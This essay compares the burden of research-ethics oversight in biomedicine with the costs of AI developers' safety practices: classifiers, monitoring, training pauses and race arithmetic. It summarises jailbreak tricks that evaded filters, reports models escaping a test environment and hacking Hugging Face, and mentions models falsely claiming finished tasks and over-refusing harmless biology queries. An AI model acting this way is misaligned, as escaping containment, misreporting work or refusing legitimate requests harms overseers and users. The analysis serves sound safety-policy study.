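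Other suspensions were also fairly short. Virginia Commonwealth University lost its permission on January 11, 2000, and OPRR accepted its plan for improvement within three weeks, although the university had to file quarterly reports until December. At Johns Hopkins, a healthy 24-year-old woman died after taking part in an asthma experiment. On July 19, 2001, OHRP suspended the university's federally funded research on people, and it approved a recovery plan four days later. Surveys, ultrasounds and similar studies could then continue, but riskier studies needed further review by the university and the government (PBS NewsHour, *Johns Hopkins to Resume Research* (2001)).

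IFP's total of eight institutions between 1998 and 2002 is probably too low. The Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) counts eight research centers in the year after Duke's suspension began, including some that the FDA halted, and nearly a dozen universities under restrictions from OPRR or its successor.

Observers disagree about how serious the failings were. IFP says inspectors concentrated on small departures from procedure, such as missing documentation. The inspector general says the inspectors found broad failings that directly affected people's rights and safety. In one study, people who had refused to take part filed a complaint because researchers contacted them so many times. Virginia Commonwealth, however, said its suspension had nothing to do with harm to participants (VCU News, *OPRR approves VCU's revised MPA*). Each description is probably right about some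 institutions.

No study appears to have measured how the suspensions affected these universities' research. Duke's lasted four days, about 1 percent of a year, so the direct loss there must have been small outside the 274 delayed studies. Universities went on hiring compliance staff in response for much longer, and by 2007 more than half of the ethics offices that answered a survey had at least three full-time employees, according to Sarah Babb's *Regulating Human Research*.

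Along with tougher enforcement, the inspector general's 1998 report recommended giving boards more flexibility and judging them by results, because they spent too much time on reviews "of questionable protective value." Two years later, enforcement had increased sharply, but there was little progress on flexibility, partly because 17 agencies had to agree to any change in the Common Rule. The paperwork that critics now complain about is therefore partly a result of earlier failures, and better oversight in the 1990s might have left American scientists with less of it today.

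### Fraud in South Korea

Ethics review is less useful against fabricated results. In 2004 and 2005, Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University reported in the journal Science that his team had made stem cell lines from cloned human embryos. A university investigation found that the team had made up the results, and Science retracted both papers in January 2006. Some of the eggs the team used came from paid donors and from junior members of Hwang's laboratory. An ethics board could have discovered this by asking about the eggs, but boards don't normally check whether data are real.

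The fraud destroyed the basis of South Korea's claim to lead the world in cloning human embryos. It is harder to tell whether it did lasting damage to the country's wider stem cell research. The country's minor part in early iPS research is weak evidence of damage, because Sweden, Singapore and Israel did no better and had no comparable scandal in the field.

### What trusted data are worth

China's experience suggests that stricter enforcement and faster research can go together. In July 2015, its drug regulator told the companies behind 1,622 pending applications to check their trial data and withdraw any application with false or incomplete data, under threat of penalties. They withdrew more than a thousand. Not all of these involved fraud, because companies with poor records also had good reason to withdraw.

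Bollyky presents this crackdown as one of the steps China took to attract trials. China also let foreign companies include Chinese hospitals in multi-country trials from 2015, and in 2017 it joined the international body that sets standards for drug trials. The number of trials in China rose afterward, but approval also became faster and insurance coverage improved, so nobody can say how much the crackdown contributed. The crackdown may also have helped speed up approval, because every withdrawn application shortened the regulator's backlog.

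Foreign regulators still don't accept all Chinese data. In February 2022 the FDA's cancer drug advisers considered sintilimab, a lung cancer drug that its makers had tested only in China. They voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run another trial before approval. Their main doubt was whether the results applied to American patients, who are more ethnically varied and usually receive a different standard treatment. Weak protection of Chinese volunteers was not the main issue. The FDA doesn't reject such data on principle. In 2023 it approved another Chinese drug, toripalimab, for a rare throat cancer based on trials in Asia.

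A fast trial is worth less if the company may have to repeat it. Suppose a trial costs half as much in China as in the United States, and there is a 50 percent chance that the FDA will demand an American trial as well. The expected saving is zero, because the company pays half the American price for certain and has an even chance of paying the full price on top. Sales in China would still make the first trial worthwhile for some companies. Inspections could reduce the risk of a repeat if the doubt concerns honesty or record-keeping, but not if it concerns which patients took part. Bollyky cites only 45 FDA inspections of Chinese trials between 2009 and July 2023.

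### How much delay prevention could justify

Kapoor and Klueter's figures allow a rough estimate of how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a setback. A field that runs 20 percent below its normal level for three years loses 0.6 of a year's output, or 6 percent of a decade's. A rule certain to prevent one such setback every ten years could slow the field by up to 6 percent and still break even. If the rule only cut the chance of a setback from 30 to 20 percent, it could slow the field by no more than 0.6 percent. That is close to the slowdown from a 60-day ethics review for a team that is idle for a tenth of the wait, and far less than the slowdown for a team that has nothing else to do.

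The 30 and 20 percent figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out a lot. Ethics rules apply to all research on people, while a scandal usually hits one field, so broad rules are harder to justify by the setbacks they prevent. But a scandal can also spread, as it did when a death in one asthma study stopped research throughout Johns Hopkins. If the loss lasted ten years instead of three, the same reduction in risk would be worth 2 percent. The calculation also omits the benefit to volunteers, whom the rules exist to protect.

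The known cases are also a biased sample. People remember Gelsinger because a decline followed his death, and they have mostly forgotten the deaths that changed nothing. Nobody hears about the disasters that a board prevented. In several of the famous cases, people broke existing rules, as He Jiankui did when he edited embryos without ethical approval. These cases support better enforcement more than they support new rules.

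A fair estimate would need the rate of serious failures under strict and lax oversight in otherwise similar places, the research lost after each failure, the share of that research that moved elsewhere, and the burden of any new rules that followed. A researcher could start with the American suspensions, comparing trials, grants and papers at the suspended universities with those at similar universities that OPRR left alone. The comparison could also show whether the universities with the weakest boards had been gaining on the others before the government stepped in.

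## What safety practices cost an AI developer

No AI developer seems to have published a full account of what safety costs it, and each available figure covers one part of the cost. Figures for running safeguards range from about 1 percent to about 20 percent of the computing power involved. Staff costs and lost sales remain mostly unmeasured.

A developer's safety tax has six main parts. Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks. Safeguards use computing power every time the model runs. Safety research needs staff and more computing power. Testing can delay a release. A developer loses sales when its model refuses harmless requests or stays off the market. It also pays to comply with safety laws. Some of these parts overlap. For example, a company that holds a model back for three months of tests also loses three months of sales.

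Governments imposed most ethics constraints in biomedicine, but AI developers choose most of their safety practices themselves and can drop any that become too expensive. The published figures therefore mostly describe practices that companies decided they could afford.

### Lost performance

The idea that safety training might weaken a model goes back to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Recent studies concentrate on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax for these models in a way that amounts to:

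safety tax on reasoning = score before safety training − score after it (or zero, if the score did not fall)

If a model solves 80 percent of a set of problems before safety training and 76 percent afterward, the tax is four percentage points. The definition excludes gains. Because scores vary by chance, the average tax over many tests would be positive even if the training had no effect.

*Safety Tax* (2025) reports experiments in which models received reasoning training and then safety training. The reasoning training made the models less safe. The safety training made them safer again but significantly lowered their accuracy on three reasoning tests. Safety training with a set of examples called DirectRefusal restored more safety than training with another set, SafeChain, but lowered accuracy more. *Safety Tax* concludes that the trade-off between safety and reasoning accuracy seems unavoidable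 when safety training comes second.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the loss by changing the training method. One approach freezes the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning while safety training adjusts the rest. The *SAVeR²* method selects training examples of moderate difficulty and gives rewards that a program can verify. If such methods work on the largest models, the loss comes from particular training methods and should shrink. The experiments in *Safety Tax* included a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models, so they are weak evidence of what the largest developers lose.

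### Computing power for safeguards

Among safety practices, misuse filters have the best-measured costs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. The filters, called *classifiers*, are separate AI models that check conversations and block dangerous ones. A prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. Anthropic later reported that an improved version still raised computing costs by 23.7 percent, while its replacement adds only about 1 percent.

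*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computing power its filters need. The older system used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. Attackers evaded it by scattering a request through a computer program or by having the model answer in riddles. A single classifier that read the request and the answer together caught more of these attacks, but used 50 percent more computing power. The team then added a less demanding classifier as a first check, which passed only about 10 percent of conversations on to the more demanding one. In the final version, the first check is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal calculations. The model has already done those calculations, so the probe needs almost no extra computing power.

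| System | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Serious vulnerabilities found per million attempts | Customer queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The two sources agree well on cost, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is a little under 1 percent. Anthropic compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the original's 0.38 percent, but the older system in the table had a rate of only 0.073 percent, so the new design can't account for most of the improvement. The lowest vulnerability rate is uncertain because it is based on one vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts.

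These filters cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that also wants to stop fraud or hacking needs further safeguards. The percentage also depends on the model being guarded, because the same filter adds proportionally more to the cost of a cheap model than to the cost of an expensive one.

OpenAI has reported using more computing power for safety. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool that reasons about whether content breaks a written safety policy. In some launches, this reasoning took up to 16 percent of total computing power. At that maximum, it added 19 percent to the computing power used for everything else (16 ÷ 84). OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy use of the tool, then adjusts as it learns what the real risks are.

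In 2026 OpenAI expanded a different safeguard, which monitors its models for misbehavior. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI did not say how much of its computing it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, it could do about 17 percent less work if it monitored everything (1 − 1/1.2), and about 5 percent less if it monitored a quarter.

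A spokesperson said that the 20 percent reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it. OpenAI later extended the monitoring, "with significant compute cost," to all customer use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools, such as running code. The company gave no figure for this cost, which could be much larger than the internal cost if customers use the model more than OpenAI's researchers do.

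Filters can also make users wait, though probably not for long. In *Exstill*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) simulated a specialized chip that their company has designed but not yet built. In the simulation, the chip checked a prompt in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than a current Nvidia chip. The Nvidia chip therefore takes at most about 0.04 seconds.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a safeguard can cost much less in the long run than it does at first. But the total cost of safeguards may not fall, because more capable models create new dangers and developers add new safeguards, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

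### Staff and safety research

Developers don't seem to publish what share of their staff or computing power goes to safety research. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. It disbanded the team the following year, so the promise is a poor measure of how much computing power the team received.

The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, on a safeguard against one category of misuse, has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, which gives some idea of the staff involved. Several managed the project or gave advice, and many probably worked on it part-time. Outside testers also spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system, nearly a year's work for one person.

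Money is probably a small part of what a developer gives up for safety. If a hypothetical developer spent $50 million on safety tests for a model that cost $10 billion to train, the tests would add half a percent to the training cost. Skilled researchers and advanced chips are harder to replace than money, and a researcher who studies safety could have spent that time making the next model more capable.

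A company reporting its safety spending would also have to decide what counts as safety research. Work on why a model invents facts makes the model safer and more useful. The company would overstate the cost of safety if it counted all of that work and understate it if it counted none.

### Time before release

OpenAI has given one clear figure for lost time, a two-week pause in one kind of training on its newest models. The pause followed internal tests of Astra on August 7, 2026, with results so strong that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research systems and tested them for weaknesses. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, with no end date.

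OpenAI's two-week pause lasted about 4 percent of a year, but the company lost less than 4 percent of its research for the year because only one kind of training stopped. During the hold on the large run, it used smaller training jobs to test its safeguards. A single pause makes later models two weeks late but, like a single wait for an ethics board, doesn't permanently slow research. The open-ended hold could delay research much more, and so could a pause before every model. Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run in November.

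The Chinese developer Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model (the numbers needed to run it) because of the hacking risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model had the best score on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in software, slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

The delay from routine testing is harder to measure, because developers describe their tests in detail but rarely say how long a finished model waited for the results. Hours of work are a poor measure of delay, since twenty people could do 1,700 hours of testing in about two weeks. Some testing also causes no delay. For example, Anthropic tried its cheaper filters on real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, while customers kept using the model those filters would protect.

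### Lost sales

A filter that refuses 0.05 percent of queries stops one in 2,000, which sounds negligible. But the refusals may fall mostly on a few professions. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which several Claude models screened biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless:

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
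| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

A biologist who faced Sonnet 5's refusal rate in daily work might well switch to a competitor. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins (the difference could be due to chance) but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. A developer whose model is better at telling the two apart can therefore lose far fewer legitimate users for roughly the same protection. However, screening sequences for danger is an unusual job, and refusals may be rarer in ordinary biology.

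Developers can also apply their strictest limits only to suspicious customers. OpenAI refuses a broader range of hacking requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Across a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited hacking requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of these figures measures how much money a developer loses, because a customer may rephrase a refused request and keep using the product. A developer could measure the loss by giving randomly chosen customers a stricter filter and comparing their cancellation rate with that of other customers. No developer appears to have published the results of such a test.

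Withholding a model probably costs more. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the AI that companies can buy off the shelf is by design less advanced than what the developers have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer some of their strongest hacking abilities only to approved customers, such as security teams. These customers may pay well, which would recover part of the lost revenue. A developer may also hold back a model for commercial reasons, such as high running costs, so not every unreleased model is a cost of safety.

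### Legal compliance

The best-known official estimate of what the EU's AI Act costs companies dates from 2021, when the European Commission proposed the law. The Commission considered a typical "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, priced at about €170,000. It expected compliance to add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4 percent, and independent checks to add another €3,000 to €7,500. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later, so the estimate is of little use for judging what the law costs OpenAI or Anthropic.

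California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. There seems to be no official estimate of its cost to developers. The cost is probably low for the leading companies, because several of them had published safety plans before the law required it. The law adds only the cost of what they would not otherwise have done, plus the risk of fines of up to $1 million per violation.

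Paperwork costs a small company about as much as a large one, so it takes a larger share of the small company's revenue. Insurance and monitoring have the same effect on small drug trials. SB 53 reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If compliance cost such a company $1 million a year, that would be less than 0.2 percent of its revenue.

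### What Moonshot gave up

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has published an unusually direct comparison of a model with and without a safety measure. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 as an *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download it and run it privately. The company can't recall the model or monitor how people use their copies, so it tried to limit what the model learned about hacking.

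According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot's model gained its hacking ability unintentionally, from security-related material in the general training data and from security exercises later in training. Moonshot removed both but kept general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the software run code the model chose.

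*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of these tasks, while the released version solved 81 percent. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3 percent, so the released model kept 48 of the 57 percentage points that Moonshot would have gained without the cuts.

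The effect on other abilities is unclear. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, compared with 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2 percent, up from 55.95 percent for K3. These scores make a large loss in coding ability unlikely, but Moonshot also gave the new model much more training than K3, which could have hidden a small loss. To settle this, the company would need to publish coding scores for the version without the cuts. Even a one-point loss would have mattered for publicity, because it would be enough to explain why Kimi came second to Claude.

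Moonshot accepted a loss to legitimate users. Security teams also write exploits to check whether a flaw is dangerous, and a model that fails twice as often is less useful to them. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, for instance in examining old code that rarely gets a security review.

The cuts may not have made the world much safer. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's test, so a hacker who finds Kimi too weak can use DeepSeek instead, much as scientists turned to other funders when the United States limited its stem cell grants. Without the cuts, Kimi would have beaten DeepSeek by about five points. Moonshot therefore avoided giving hackers a stronger open model than they already had, but Kimi came second in an ability that Moonshot did not want to advertise.

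Government tests also suggest a limited effect. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In July, AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. In December, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the new model matched Anthropic's best hacking model of June on three other simulated networks, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

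That result is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim of staying behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But open models were already about three months behind closed ones, so the result doesn't show that the removal caused the gap. The removal may have had only modest drawbacks mainly because it had little effect.

### Safety work that pays for itself

Some safety work makes a product better. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2022, OpenAI trained a model on people's ratings of its answers, and raters preferred it to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT later that year. The method also lowered the first model's scores on some standard language tests, so a developer that looked only at those tests would have concluded that one of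 the industry's most profitable techniques made the model worse.

Buyers want reliable models, and developers advertise reliability. Moonshot announced that K3.1 Pro made false claims in 8.3 percent of cases on a deliberately difficult test, down from 23.4 percent for K3. Futurum Group notes that Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to falsely report that it had finished a task. Safety researchers worry about that kind of deception, and customers who pay for the work have an even more immediate reason to object.

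Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has encouraged safety because the pressure to release new models gave companies a strong incentive to build better tools for finding and correcting misbehavior. His main example is Petri, an AI system that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception or sabotage. A separate model scores the results, which gives engineers a number to improve. Models' misbehavior scores on Petri fell during 2025 while models became more capable, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress.

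The trend is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the work paid for itself, because Rinehart doesn't compare it with the cost of the work or any extra sales. Engineers who train a model to do well on one test may also raise its score more than they improve its behavior. Rinehart himself calls xAI, another leading developer, "a different story altogether," although it faces the same competition, so market pressure evidently leaves companies some choice about how much safety work to do.

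The commercial case for preventing harm is also much stronger for some dangers than for others. Customers notice when a model invents facts or deletes files, and may pay more for one that doesn't. But a filter that stops a stranger from designing a biological weapon almost entirely benefits people other than the customer, so developers have little commercial reason to pay for it beyond fear of scandal, lawsuits or regulation.

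Anthropic's success does not prove that safety practices barely slow a developer down. The company stresses safety more than most, and its models were at or near the top of independent rankings in late 2026, but nobody can observe what it would have achieved without its safety practices. It may lead because of talented staff, good training data or plentiful computing power. A rich leader can also afford precautions that would ruin a weaker company, much as the top American universities coped best with the limits on stem cell funding.

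Rankings also compare Anthropic with rivals whose own safety practices hold them back. OpenAI paused training in August, days after Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were strong enough for it to continue. Ability tests do not measure delayed releases, customers turned away, withheld models or the computing power that filters use. Still, Anthropic's ranking shows that a well-funded developer can pay for extensive safety work and compete for first place.

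## When a cost to one developer would decide a race

A developer that can afford its safety practices might still lose a race because of them, if the race is close and the winner keeps the lead for good. People who worry about this usually expect the winner to be China or an American company that cares less about safety. Current safety practices probably cost too little to put China ahead. A pause of a year or more by the United States alone could do so, and a six-week delay to every model could make an American company lose its lead over its American rivals.

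### The argument and its premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness that a lead of one to three years on *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, "could mean as utterly decisive a military advantage" as the American-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War. With better technology, the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31.

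Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the race argument against pauses but not against every safety measure. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

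Others also use this argument against safety rules. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander names David Sacks, then the White House's "AI and crypto czar," as a prominent example. Alexander thinks the effect of safety rules on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain."

A safety practice can decide a race only if four things are true. The practice must slow the developer down, and its rivals must not face the same delay. The total delay must be longer than the developer's lead, and the developer must be unable to regain that lead.

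### How far ahead the leaders are

Alexander estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, a lead worth one to two years of progress. Estimates based on the models themselves are lower. Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, puts American models "at least several months ahead." *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors slowing down, gives a range of four to eight months. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other (reproduced in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

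Chinese developers stay closer to American ones than their computing power would suggest, partly through *distillation*, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Estimates of the gap are also uncertain because developers in both countries keep some models private. If an American company withholds a model for safety reasons, the visible gap shrinks, but the company's researchers can still use the model.

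A lead of about six months over China and three months over an American rival is a reasonable working assumption.

### Safety rules and chips

Alexander estimated the cost of the main American safety bills, which would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. He put the tests at $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train, or a tenth of a percent of the training cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for the next round of rules, such as outside audits.

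A 2 percent increase in training costs would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to 9.8-fold. If every tenfold difference is worth one to two years, as Alexander assumes, the lost time comes to less than a week. The same calculation works for larger burdens:

| Change | American advantage in computing power | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2% to costs | 10 → 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
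| Monitoring that adds 20% to all computing | 10 → 8.3 times | 1–2 months |
| Ten rules that add 10% each | 10 → 3.9 times | 5–10 months |
| Selling advanced chips to China | 10 → 2 times | 8–17 months |

OpenAI reported the 20 percent figure for the models its expanded monitoring covers, so applying it to all computing is a pessimistic case. Alexander concedes that ten rules at 10 percent each could decide a close race, but nobody has proposed anything like that.

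The last row uses a projection by IFP, the think tank behind many of the proposals to reform ethics boards. IFP expected the United States to add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if the government allowed direct sales to China. These ratios cover only one year's additions, so the total advantage would take several years to fall to twofold. Even so, chip policy could matter far more than the safety bills. Alexander finds it odd that Sacks opposed safety rules because of China while working to loosen the controls on chips.

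Anthropic also considers chips the most important factor. It cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. With tighter chip controls and less distillation, Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, but Alexander and IFP reach similar conclusions.

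Alexander's estimate does not cover pauses, which cost time directly.

### When repeated delays use up a lead

If a developer is *L* weeks ahead and loses *d* weeks in every model generation, while its rival loses none, the lead lasts for *L/d* generations. With a six-week delay in each generation, a 26-week lead lasts about four generations (26 ÷ 6 ≈ 4.3). Two weeks remain after the fourth delay, and the fifth puts the developer behind. If the six-week delay happens only once, the developer keeps a 20-week lead however many generations follow.

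| Lead at the start | Generations it lasts at 2 weeks each | At 6 weeks each | At 12 weeks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 6.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 26 weeks | 13 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 52 weeks | 26 | 8.7 | 4.3 |

The danger is greater among American companies because they are close together. If a company three months ahead were the only one to wait six weeks in each generation, it would lose its lead in the third. But Congress can impose the same wait on all American companies, which it can't do to Chinese ones.

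The formula assumes that rivals lose no time, but some do. OpenAI's training pauses, for example, partly offset any time Anthropic lost that autumn. If a rival loses *r* weeks per generation, the lead lasts for *L/(d − r)* generations. If the leader loses six weeks per generation and the rival loses two, a 26-week lead lasts 6.5 generations. If both lose six weeks, the lead lasts indefinitely.

China also has AI rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to control what it produces, and those whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules can delay a release, but they interfere less with research because the 2023 rules exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the public. They also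 deal more with political content and social stability than with AI that escapes control.

Chinese developers seem to do less to prevent dangerous misuse. According to Anthropic, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An American government center found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. Since then, Moonshot has removed hacking material from its training data and Z.ai has delayed a release, so Chinese developers now give up something for safety, but probably still less than American developers do.

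### Copying and theft

A follower that copies the leader slows down when the leader does. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up, although it is only four to eight months behind. China would move at between a third and two thirds of its normal speed because it would have no new American models to distill or methods to borrow.

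If the same proportion holds for short delays, a six-week American delay would shorten the lead over China by only two to four weeks. A 26-week lead would then last 6.5 to 13 generations instead of 4.3. This doesn't help an American company against its American rivals unless they also depend on copying it.

Theft could erase a lead much faster than any safety practice could. The AI Futures Project says American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so a Chinese developer might obtain a very capable model soon after an American company trains it. Slowing down to improve security could therefore leave the United States further ahead. Suppose a theft would erase a 26-week lead, and six weeks of security work would make theft less likely. On average, the work saves more of the lead than it uses up if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 23 percentage points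 (6 ÷ 26). That is a large reduction to achieve in six weeks, but a smaller one would be enough if the work delayed progress by less than six weeks.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects.

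Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The two statements are compatible because Amodei was talking about the start of one training run, while Lifland was estimating when AI would reach a dangerous level of ability.

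The estimate is so low because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models and improving models that have already been through pretraining. They can apply what they learn to the postponed run, which will start later but with better methods. If a 42-day delay sets Anthropic back only two or three days, other work makes up for about 94 percent of the delay. The same kind of substitution protected American stem cell research, but here it happens inside one company.

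The estimate is best read as a delay to Anthropic's own dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI or Google would have reached that level first, the delay does not postpone the world's first dangerous model. The estimate also seems to leave out the 100 employees, and taking them off other work could set Anthropic back more than postponing the run.

Even losing six weeks would use up less than half of a three-month lead over an American rival and less than a quarter of a six-month lead over China. If Lifland is right, the actual loss is about 3 percent of the three-month lead. Anthropic could still lose sales if its next model comes out after a competitor's.

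### When AI speeds up AI research

AI models now do part of the work of building their successors, which makes simple arithmetic about delays less reliable. Suppose AI lets the leader do research 1.5 times as fast as its rival. The lead, measured in weeks of the rival's work, then grows by half a week every week, so the leader can make up for a complete six-week stop in 12 weeks. But if the rival gets the faster AI first, the rival gains ground instead, and the delay sets the leader back much further.

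Amodei wants the law to slow this process by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve later ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days. Lifland estimated the effect of both waiting periods, assuming that developers apply them to every improved model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

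| Wait for each new model | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland warns that his figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm his figures, since both come from the same model.

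If the estimates are roughly right, a 14-day wait would not decide any of these races. A 60-day wait would add 18 weeks of delay in total, which is less than a six-month lead over China but more than a three-month lead over an American rival. An American company that adopted the longer wait alone would therefore run a serious risk of falling behind that rival, but if all American companies adopted it, the country would probably stay ahead of China.

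Critics of the 14-day wait think it is far too short to be useful. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate self-improving AI from the dangerous stage. Six 14-day waits would then delay that stage by 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one.

There may be few model generations left in which delays could add up. In November METR, which tests AI models, reported on how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, takes the report as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away unless someone slows it down. If a new generation came every six months, two years would contain four, and a six-week delay in each would add up to 24 weeks, nearly all of a six-month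 lead.

### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice*, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2013, is the classic model of how rivalry affects how much safety developers choose. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds the AI first, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's level of safety.

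A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by accepting a level of safety at least Δ below the leader's. Its expected value is then at most *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. The follower will therefore stay back as long as the leader's safety is no higher than:

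s = Δ / e (or 1, if Δ is greater than e)

With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. A leader that is far enough ahead gives up no safety.

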